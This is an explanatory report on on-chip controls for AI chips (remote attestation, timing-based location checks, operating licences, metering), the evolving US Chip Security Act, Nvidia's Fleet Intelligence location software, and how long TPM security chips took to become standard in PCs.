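# What hardware security rollouts predict about on-chip AI compute controls

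## What are on-chip controls on AI compute, and how do they work?

On-chip controls on AI compute are features of an AI chip or its firmware that report, prove or restrict how and where someone uses the chip. An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A common example in the literature is the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia makes for data centres. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device's hardware, and manufacturers can usually update it. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of the largest models get their compute by linking many chips into one cluster, in some cases more than 100,000.

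The proposals developed around US export rules. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have had no reliable way to track a chip after its first sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. He installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Moving exported chips to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them is usually called diversion. An earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), proposed building enforcement of the export rules into the chips themselves, and suggested that the controls could later be used to check compliance with international agreements on AI.

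Most of these controls are still designs or prototypes, so evidence about how long they would take to spread and how well they would resist attempts to bypass them has to come from older hardware protections: security chips in PCs, protected areas inside processors, security features in game consoles, and the limits that chipmakers have put on their own products. The comparison is reasonable because the newer controls use much the same mechanisms.

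### The chain of trust

These mechanisms use digital signatures. Whoever holds a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key, usually with a certificate. It also fixes the public key that the chip will use to check its firmware. The first code the chip runs is in the boot ROM, which the factory writes once and no update can change. These keys and this code form the root of trust, on which all the chip's other security checks depend.

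In secure boot, code in the chip's boot ROM checks the firmware's signature when the power comes on and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. Some chips add rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory so that an owner cannot go back to an old release with known flaws (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

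Remote attestation is a process in which a chip uses a signed statement to prove to someone elsewhere what it is and what software it runs. A verifier, perhaps a cloud customer or a regulator, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it started, attaches the random number and signs both. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware, then accepts or rejects the statement. Because the random number is new each time, no one can pass off an old statement as a current one.

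In a PC, a component called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys and records which software started. Some video games rely on it to keep cheats out. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. Code inside it can keep data secret and sign results even on a computer that someone else runs.

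*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), drawing on a study by the research organisation RAND, reports that Nvidia's H100 GPU already has the whole chain: keys fused into the chip at manufacture, secure boot, and attestation reports that a secure enclave in the server's main processor verifies. But Nvidia built these features for cloud computing, where customers who share hardware want protection from one another and from the host. The features do not defend the GPU against physical attack.

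A governance control has to withstand attacks by the person holding the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, stress that this is unusual for chip security, which has mostly aimed to protect the user. Game console makers know the problem well. The damage from a failure depends on which part fails. A manufacturer can repair firmware with an update, but a flaw in the boot ROM stays in every chip already sold. Anyone with a stolen device key can sign false statements that look genuine.

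There are two main levels of defence against physical interference. A tamper-resistant device is difficult to interfere with, or stops working when it detects interference. A tamper-evident device retains traces of interference that an inspector can find, but does not prevent it. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the resources to defeat. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties, by analogy with nuclear inspection, since a state might break into its own chips but should expect to get caught. Petrie and Aarne agree for claims about how a chip has already been used, provided that tampering with large numbers of devices would be noticed. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets through. Tamper evidence also helps little with smuggled chips, because inspectors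 will never see them.

### Location verification

Location verification means checking where a chip is. Satellite positioning looks like the obvious method, but its signals often fail to get through the walls of data centres, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and a determined owner can falsify them. Most proposals use timing instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the round trip took. No signal outruns its physical limit, so the delay caps the distance:

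distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to a security engineer at the chip company Rambus quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server, dividing by two because the signal travels out and back.

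The 1,000 km figure assumes that the signal travelled through ordinary fibre. *Quantum position verification*, a cryptography paper, gives a strict bound that uses the speed of light instead of the speed in fibre. Under that bound, the same 10 milliseconds would allow 1,500 km. The chip is often much closer than either figure because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. An owner can add delay too, but this only widens the circle of possible locations, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a chip as being in a forbidden country whenever the measurements don't rule out that country.

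Precision thus depends on having landmarks nearby. The round trip in fibre must take less than 5 milliseconds to show that a chip has not crossed a border 500 km from the landmark. Each landmark places the chip within a circle, so several landmarks place it where the circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned outline of how such a system might run, describes each landmark taking about 20 measurements and keeping the shortest. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so in this outline the server's main processor passes the messages along without getting access to the chip's key.

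The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that timing methods can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, and judged a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a June test that used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. The test placed a server with Nvidia's B200 chips within 44 km of its claimed data centre, near the precise end of IAPS's range, and rejected all 11 decoy sites. This is encouraging for honest operators, but rejecting wrong addresses is easier than catching an owner who is trying to mislead the probes.

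Timing shows only that some device within the circle answered. The signature ties the answer to a particular chip, as long as the signing key stays secret. Someone with physical access to the chip could extract the key, so Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each GPU be recognised by quirks of its hardware. Their method matched chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

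A location check can lead only to a report to a regulator, or it can be used for region locking, which disables a chip if its location cannot be verified. The difference is politically contentious. According to CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, the 2025 text of this US bill on chip location may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

### Licences, meters and limits on linking

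An operating licence is a signed permission that expires after a set time or, in some designs, a set amount of computation. A chip without a valid licence slows down or stops. This requires no "off" signal, so it works even on a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

O'Gara and colleagues break the mechanism into a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that acts when no valid licence is present. The chip holds the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can alter, and uses it to reject forged licences. Each licence works only on the chip it names. To prevent reuse, each licence also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted. In the RAND version that Ansari describes, a GPU without a licence drops to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences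 to unlock features of processors they own.

Whoever issues the licences can switch off other people's data centres, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. The US National Security Agency met similar resistance in the 1990s when it promoted the Clipper chip, which gave officials a built-in way to listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues write that worries about privacy and weak security kept the chip from being widely adopted.

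A chip that meters computation counts its own work and signs the total. A regulator could use the count to check whether a training run crossed a legal threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. Ansari regards them as the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware. The regulator would also need to know which chips took part in the run, since an owner could report only half the cluster.

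Limits on linking chips address large-scale training directly, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. In the "fixed set" version, chips exchange data quickly within a preset group and slowly with everything else. In the "adjustable cap" version, each chip checks the identity of its neighbours and connects to only as many as its current authorisation allows. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so fixed sets need a way to replace them. Training methods that work over slower links are a more serious problem for both versions. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than the largest, but every improvement in such methods makes limits on links less useful, with little effect on licences and location checks.

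### Two designs for future chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes the most ambitious general design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). The design puts the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can measure the work, encrypt data and sign claims about what happened. It could confirm, for example, that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train without revealing the exact figure. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate system wipes the keys and can optionally blow fuses to disable the chip permanently.

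The owner might set the rules that the guarantee processor enforces, or a group of states might have to agree on them. Updates could be compulsory, with the processor blocking the chip if it had not received one for, say, three months. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival governments can look for hidden back doors. They are confident that some variant is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Can hardware save us from software* reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 but describes the technology as not yet ready for deployment. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

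*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading the defence across the whole chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" each control some minor but necessary piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data. Each block keeps its own allowance, which is zero at power-on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. At zero the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them. In the main design the blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal.

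Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari finds the transistor budget tight once designers add the protections that bank card makers have learned to include. Licensing would also be a heavy administrative burden. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. The design helps only with chips that haven't been made yet.

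### How ready are they?

Ansari's paper is the most systematic attempt to sort these ideas by maturity. It reviews 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. It rates each on a four-point scale adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. A mechanism can have two ratings if its variants differ in maturity.

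| Control | Variant | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Timing, in software | Near-term |
| Location verification | Built into tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation | On existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Remote attestation | Secure against hostile states | Requires R&D |
| Metering of computation | On the chip | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences and off-switches | Enforced in hardware | Requires R&D |
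| Limits on linking chips | Outside the chip | Near-term |
| Limits on linking chips | On the chip | Speculative |

The top tier consists of cloud providers' records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection and export controls, none of which needs new features in the chip. Ansari's main finding is that a treaty between rivals would rely most on mechanisms that still require R&D, namely on-chip metering, off-switches and proof of training (records that let an inspector confirm how a developer produced a model).

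The ratings come from a review of published work, so they would not reflect unpublished progress inside chip companies. Where sources disagreed, the ratings follow the more cautious view. They also don't rule out a weaker licence being available sooner. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware could make existing chips request periodic authorisation without new hardware, though the chips would not be fully resistant to physical attack.

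### What does hardware add?

Lennart Heim, who studies compute governance, cautioned in 2024 that hardware controls are worthwhile only where they add something software cannot. Cloud companies already know who rents their chips and for how long. If a regulator trusts the company, a report from its billing system may work as well as a signed usage count from the chip, without requiring a chip redesign.

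Proponents reply that an owner can modify or replace ordinary software, whereas a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. They also question how separate hardware and software controls are. O'Gara and colleagues point out that many controls could arrive as software or firmware updates that use security hardware already in the chip, so the added cost may be small.

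The reply succeeds when the owner is the suspect, because no billing record covers a smuggled chip in a private building, while an expiring licence might still restrict its use. The caution is more convincing when the owner is a cooperative cloud provider. The June 2026 experiment strengthens it, since the experiment's probes checked a server's rough location from outside without a key from the vendor. The case for hardware therefore has to be made separately for each control and each kind of owner.

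### Five milestones

Even a control that passes Heim's test can be "deployed" in several senses, often years apart. Five milestones keep them separate:

1. Specified: someone has published a design or standard detailed enough for manufacturers to build.
2. Shipping: customers can buy devices that contain the control.
3. Required on new devices: a law, or a company with power over the market, keeps out new devices that lack it.
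4. Present in most of the installed stock, meaning all the devices or computing power in use at a given time.
5. Required for use: a device or service will not work, or its owner breaks a rule, unless the control is active.

"Full deployment" has no date until someone picks one of these milestones. Remote attestation on AI chips has reached the second, since the H100 offers it, but an H100 computes just as fast if its owner never uses attestation. CNAS expected this kind of gap between availability and use when it wrote that mandated features "need not be used immediately". Even if a government required a control on every new chip, most chips in use could for years be legacy chips, which lack the control.

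The milestones don't have to come in order. A firmware licence sent to existing chips could reach most of the installed stock before any law required it on new ones. The timing of the fourth milestone also depends on whether we count chips or computing power. Newer chips are more powerful, so a control that arrives with a new generation will cover half of all computing power before it covers half of all chips.

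## How far had on-chip controls got by December 2026?

By early December 2026, the on-chip control closest to compulsory use was software that estimates a chip's location. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia had just announced that one class of customer would have to run it. Congress was close to passing a law on the same subject, the Chip Security Act, but the final text was not yet public. Stronger controls, such as operating licences and secure meters, were still research projects.

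### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* has become slower and more permissive since Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025. The first draft gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they were exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. It also required licensed exporters to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

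In a second stage, the Commerce Department would have a year to study other controls, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. The Secretary would then have two years to require any that the study found appropriate. The draft did not require a kill switch, but the department could have required one through this process. CAIS Action Fund says that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch. The June 2026 text contains a clause to that effect, but this first draft does not.

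The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The revision, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), doubled the deadline to one year and made location verification one of about four options, with the choice left to the Commerce Department. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would also meet the requirement.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection seems right and doesn't depend on legal training. The smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case exploited much the same weakness.

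In June, Huizenga offered the bill again as an amendment to a larger House bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the one-year deadline but adds an assessment before it.

| Version | Time allowed after enactment | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, first draft | 180 days | Location verification |
| March 2026, House committee | One year | Location checks, audits, company certifications or other methods |
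| June 2026, amendment | One year, with a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 | The same options, as far as they fit the report's recommendations |

An important change is easy to miss in the last cell of the table. The March version required controls "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version requires them only to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations, so a cautious report from the department would lead to a weak rule.

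The amendment also weakened the second stage. The study of stronger controls is now due two years after enactment instead of one, and the Secretary "may", rather than "shall", require what it recommends. The list of methods to study no longer includes checking a chip's workload or altering stolen chips, although a catch-all for other methods remains. Nothing in the amendment directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (limits on where a chip will work) or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. The amendment does not forbid these controls either, so a determined Secretary might still try to require them.

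The June text covers data-centre AI chips, and computers containing them, that go to any foreign country. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches, products not designed or marketed for data centres, and every chip inside the United States. An H100 already running in Malaysia would need nothing new while its owner kept it, but transferring it to another user there could bring it under the rule. The department could also keep a register of exported chips that lists each chip's location and current user.

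The most important provision for on-chip controls is the definition of a "chip security mechanism", because it includes measures that don't rely on the chip itself. A US cloud company could certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of its chips abroad, and a foreign buyer could submit to audits. If the Commerce Department accepted those options everywhere, exporters could comply without any on-chip controls. Enactment would therefore not be enough to reach the third milestone, "required on new devices". Reaching it would depend on which options the department chose, and the June text lets it choose differently for different regions and companies.

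### The defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other bills like to attach them to it. By July 2026 the Senate's leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

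In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills, while three conservative groups wrote to House leaders demanding that the bills stay in the defence bill. By mid-October, Congress had two versions of the defence bill to reconcile, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

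On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled for the first time that he supported adding the chip bills to the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the bills needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Bloomberg expected them to release the package within days.

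As of 4 December, there was no final text and no law. The June amendment is the best available guide to the eventual deadlines, but negotiators may have changed it. According to Faisal's summary, the Commerce Department would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad, which is consistent with the amendment.

If the president signed a bill on 31 December 2026 with the June deadlines, the department's report would be due by 29 July 2027, its proposed rule by 27 September, and the final rule by the end of 2027. The department could move faster. It could also do little, because the June text lets the Secretary waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips without such controls. The Secretary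 must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. That test is demanding, but the officials applying it would belong to an administration that opposed the bills in August.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. It announced its location software in December 2025 as an optional install for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

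On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes. The main change affects "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that those outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which is free. Nvidia says it wants to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Politics probably played a part too, since chief executive Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress from 1 December (*Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance*, ABC News, 2026).

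EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes how the software combines telemetry, meaning readings that a server sends about its own equipment, with communication delays to indicate whether a chip is at its authorised site. The delay measurement relies on the same principle as the ping-based designs.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, a check can easily tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but it cannot reliably tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait, or identify the building a chip is in.

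A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese AI companies can rent computing power in foreign data centres over the internet, and a chip in Malaysia that trains a Chinese company's model would pass every location check. Nvidia and Congress are treating remote access as a separate problem. Martin reports that Nvidia will also implement new Commerce Department rules on it, and Faisal describes language in the AI Overwatch Act aimed at it.

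Missing reports are harder to interpret, because a chip that stops reporting may have failed, lost its connection or been smuggled to China. Nvidia can use the software to see that something is wrong, but someone still has to find out what. If a smuggler never installs the software, the missing reports will go unnoticed unless Nvidia or a regulator has a list of chips that should be reporting. The register in the June text would help with this, which makes it one of the more useful parts of the bill.

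More than 100,000 GPUs is a limited reach, since some single clusters are that large. The new rule will raise the number, though Voltgrid News found that Nvidia had given no start date. The rule applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, and it might not cover a private company that buys servers through a reseller, as the Malaysian shell company did.

Software location checks have reached the shipping milestone. For foreign neoclouds, they are moving towards the fifth milestone, "required for use", before any law has required them on new devices and long before most installed devices have them. Nvidia could skip stages because the control is software, so it did not have to wait for a new generation of chips. It could also use its commercial leverage over customers in place of a regulator's powers.

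### Is it feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

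Foster's account is weak evidence on its own. He wants the bill to pass, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm what he said. But two and a half weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to run a location check that already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It is hard to see how Nvidia could do that if it believed software location checks were infeasible.

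The association's objection is stronger when a chip's owner wants to fool the check. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can monitor customers who install the software and leave it alone, but not that the check would survive an owner's attempts to deceive it. The bill's drafters seem to have accepted part of the objection, since the June text limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment and lets the department fall back on audits.

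### Would it make chips less secure?

Another objection is that any new control gives attackers something new to attack. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in August 2025, writing that back doors and kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

Several of the bill's provisions address the concern that on-chip controls could weaken a chip's security. The May 2025 draft already directed the Commerce Department to examine whether stronger controls would introduce new vulnerabilities. The June text adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. It also makes reducing confidentiality and security risks a priority when the department considers stronger controls.

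The objection is much stronger against off-switches than against location checks. An attacker who took over a licensing system might be able to stop data centres in many countries at once. An attacker who corrupted a location check could produce false alarms or hide a stolen chip, but the computers would keep running. The location data would still be sensitive, because a register showing where every advanced chip outside the United States is, and who uses it, would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services.

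Monitoring also affects the neoclouds' tenants, who never agreed to it, because their work runs on the machines where the neocloud installs the software. In *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, a German article on the new requirement, Seyfferth (2026) asks what tenants should clarify about the data the service collects.

### China's objection

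China objected to on-chip controls before Nvidia had announced any. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and back-door risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

Nvidia's later announcement of Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict that denial, because a back door is a hidden way to get into or control a device, and customers know about Fleet Intelligence and install it. But that may not reassure Beijing much, because the June text would apply to exports to every foreign country. Chips sold to China under licence would therefore need a security mechanism too, perhaps one that reports to an American company.

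China attacked the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains when the Senate moved to put them into the defence package in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The practical risk for the United States is that buyers who dislike monitoring will choose chips without it. This would matter little while Nvidia's chips are clearly better than the alternatives, but more as the alternatives improve. The waiver in the June text, which depends partly on the volume of foreign chips without such controls, looks like a response to that risk.

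### In use, and still on paper

The table places each control at the furthest milestone it had reached by 5 December 2026.

| Control | Furthest point reached | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Shipping; Nvidia has announced a requirement for foreign neoclouds | A start date, a law, and evidence against hostile owners |
| Remote attestation | Shipping on the H100 and later chips | Any general duty to use it |
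| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Research | A product |
| Secure metering of computation | Research; the H100's counters serve debugging | Protection against the owner |
| Hardened licences and off-switches | Published designs and early prototypes | A product, and a body that states would trust to issue licences |
| On-chip limits on linking | Concept | A working design |

Nvidia had commercial reasons to build the controls in the first two rows. Cloud customers wanted attestation to protect their data, and Nvidia wanted to show Congress that it was acting on smuggling while it still hoped to sell chips abroad. Licences and meters have no comparable market in AI chips. Buyers of Intel On Demand pay for extra features, whereas a governance licence would take away something the buyer already has.

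The law would do little to close that gap soon. If the June text took effect at the end of 2026, the first study of stronger mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and the Secretary would have until about the end of 2030 to require any that the study recommended. Chip designers would then need time to build them, unless they had already started.

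## How long did security chips take to become standard in PCs?

The first widely used standard for the TPM, a component that stores keys and records what software a PC started, came out in late 2003. Microsoft made TPMs compulsory on new models of Windows PC in July 2016, nearly thirteen years later. Windows itself first required one in 2021, and Microsoft ended ordinary support for the previous version, which didn't, in 2025. Engineering explains only a small part of the delay. The TPM is a useful precedent because it began roughly where AI chip controls are now: companies had specifications and some working hardware, but few customers were asking for either.

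### The dates

| Date | Event | What it made compulsory | Time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft form an alliance to design trusted hardware | Nothing | |
| Late 2003 | The alliance's successor publishes TPM 1.2 | Nothing | 4 years |
| July 2007 | The US Defense Department adopts a purchasing rule | TPM 1.2 on its new computers, where available | Under 4 years |
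| 2014 | The industry group publishes TPM 2.0 | Nothing | About 7 years |
| July 2016 | Microsoft changes its rules for PC makers | TPM 2.0 on new models of Windows PC | About 2 years |
| October 2021 | Microsoft releases Windows 11 | TPM 2.0 for the newest Windows | 5 years |
| October 2025 | Microsoft ends ordinary support for Windows 10 | Windows 11 for free, routine updates | 4 years |

The answer depends heavily on where the count starts. Microsoft's 2016 rule came almost thirteen years after TPM 1.2 but only about two years after TPM 2.0. The newer version took less time because by 2014 chipmakers knew how to build the component and Windows already supported it. For AI chips, the two-year figure is the better guide to controls that extend something already on the chip, such as remote attestation, and the thirteen-year figure to operating licences and secure meters, which no AI chip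 yet has.

According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, TPMs arrived in millions of business machines around 2006, when Microsoft released BitLocker, a disk encryption feature that can keep its key in the TPM. The Defense Department's rule then gave makers of business laptops another reason to include one. But a large buyer could make the TPM normal in one part of the market without making it standard in the rest, and the rule gave makers no reason to put one in a cheap family desktop. Microsoft, which had power over nearly every PC maker, didn't impose its own rule until nine years after the Defense Department's.

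Even the later rules left exceptions. The 2016 rule applied to new models but not to PCs people already owned. After Windows 11 came out, Microsoft documented an unsupported way to install it on a PC with only the older TPM 1.2, then withdrew the instructions in early 2025. A PC without any TPM can still run Windows 10. On the scale of deployment milestones, the TPM has reached "required on new devices" and "present in most of the installed stock", but for PCs in general it has never quite reached "required for use".

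### Why it took so long

Many people opposed security hardware in PCs. In early 1999 Intel put a readable serial number in its Pentium III processor. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel dropped the feature from later chips. The TPM alliance formed in October 1999, during this dispute. In 2002 Microsoft announced a project called Palladium, which would have used similar hardware to run protected programs that the rest of the PC could not inspect. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that such designs would move control of the PC from its owner to software and media companies.

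Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium, and BitLocker was the main part to survive. PC makers responded to the criticism by shipping TPMs switched off, leaving owners to enable them in a firmware menu that most people never open. This was a reasonable concession on privacy, but it left many TPMs unused for years. The worry persisted, and in 2013 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned that using Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 meant some loss of control over the machine.

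The critics had less to fight than they feared, because the TPM had so little to do. BitLocker came only with the business and premium editions of Windows, so most home users got no benefit from the chip. The more ambitious use was remote attestation, and here the trouble was mundane. A TPM keeps a running record of start-up by combining each new measurement with the previous value:

new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next program)

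Attestation relies on a short fingerprint called a hash. To judge the final hash, a verifier needs a list of correct values, which grows with every firmware update and every difference between PC models. According to Unmitigated Risk, nobody built the infrastructure to distribute and maintain these values at scale, so a TPM could report what had started, but nobody could tell whether it was what should have started. The complaint is more persuasive because the blog's author supports the technology.

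AI chips could have the same gap. It should be easier to close, since a few companies make nearly all of the relevant chips and could publish the approved values. But someone has to be responsible for publishing them, and putting an attestation key in the chip doesn't determine who that is.

China and Russia restricted imports of foreign encryption hardware, so PC makers sold machines there without an active TPM, and China promoted a domestic alternative. Microsoft also exempted some special-purpose and custom-ordered systems from having the TPM switched on. These exceptions didn't stop the rollout elsewhere, but they would do much more damage to an export control because China is its main target.

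### What got it into most machines

Early TPMs were separate chips that manufacturers had to buy and fit to each circuit board. The most important change came in 2013, when Intel began offering a version that ran inside its own processors and chipsets. AMD did something similar. After that, PC makers could supply a TPM at almost no extra cost, and people who bought a new processor usually got one automatically.

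People were also replacing their PCs anyway, so nobody had to recall old machines or add parts to them. Microsoft could require a security chip in new models, wait five years, and then release an operating system designed for PCs that had one. AI chip controls could benefit from both effects, since designers would build most of them into the processor from the start and data centres replace their chips as better ones appear.

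Most business PCs in use had a working TPM 2.0 by late 2022 at the latest, six years after Microsoft's rule and eight after the specification. In October 2022, a year after Windows 11 came out, the network inventory software company Lansweeper analysed about 30 million Windows devices in 60,000 organisations. BetaNews' *Considerably more businesses running Windows 7 than Windows 11* (2022) reports that about 65% of the workstations had a TPM that met the Windows 11 requirement and just over 15% had one that failed. The other 20% were "not TPM compatible" or had it switched off.

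That 20% combines PCs whose TPM is switched off, which need only a settings change, with PCs that have no TPM and need new hardware. A government counting AI chips would have to count those with a dormant attestation feature separately from those without one, because the former are far easier to bring under a rule. For much of the TPM's history, it was also normal for the chip to be present and switched on while nothing important depended on it.

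Processors were a bigger barrier to Windows 11 than the TPM. In the same Lansweeper data, 42.74% of workstations failed because of their processors, since Microsoft supported only fairly recent ones. A PC that Windows 11 rejects may therefore still have a security chip.

### How many PCs have moved to Windows 11?

Windows 11 took between three and four years to reach half of desktops, spreading slowly until the end of Windows 10 support was close. In November 2024, three years after its release, it had 34.9% of desktops against 61.8% for Windows 10, according to StatCounter figures in heise online's *Windows 10: Market share increases*. A year later it had 53.7%, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling*.

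StatCounter measures visits to a sample of websites, so its figures describe web traffic and only indirectly the number of machines. TechRadar's *Has the death of Windows 10 finally begun?* (2026) shows Windows 11 going from 50.73% at the end of December 2025 to 72.78% in February 2026, but owners are very unlikely to have switched that many machines in two months. The long-term trend is probably right, but the exact figures are unreliable, and other methods give somewhat different answers.

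| Population | Date | Windows 11 | Windows 10 | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop web traffic worldwide | Autumn 2026 | Over 70% | Almost 28% | Visits to websites |
| Corporate networks | July 2026 | 78.8% | 16.9% | Lansweeper's scans of customers' devices |
| HP's installed base | May 2026 | Not given | About 30% | HP's statement to investors |
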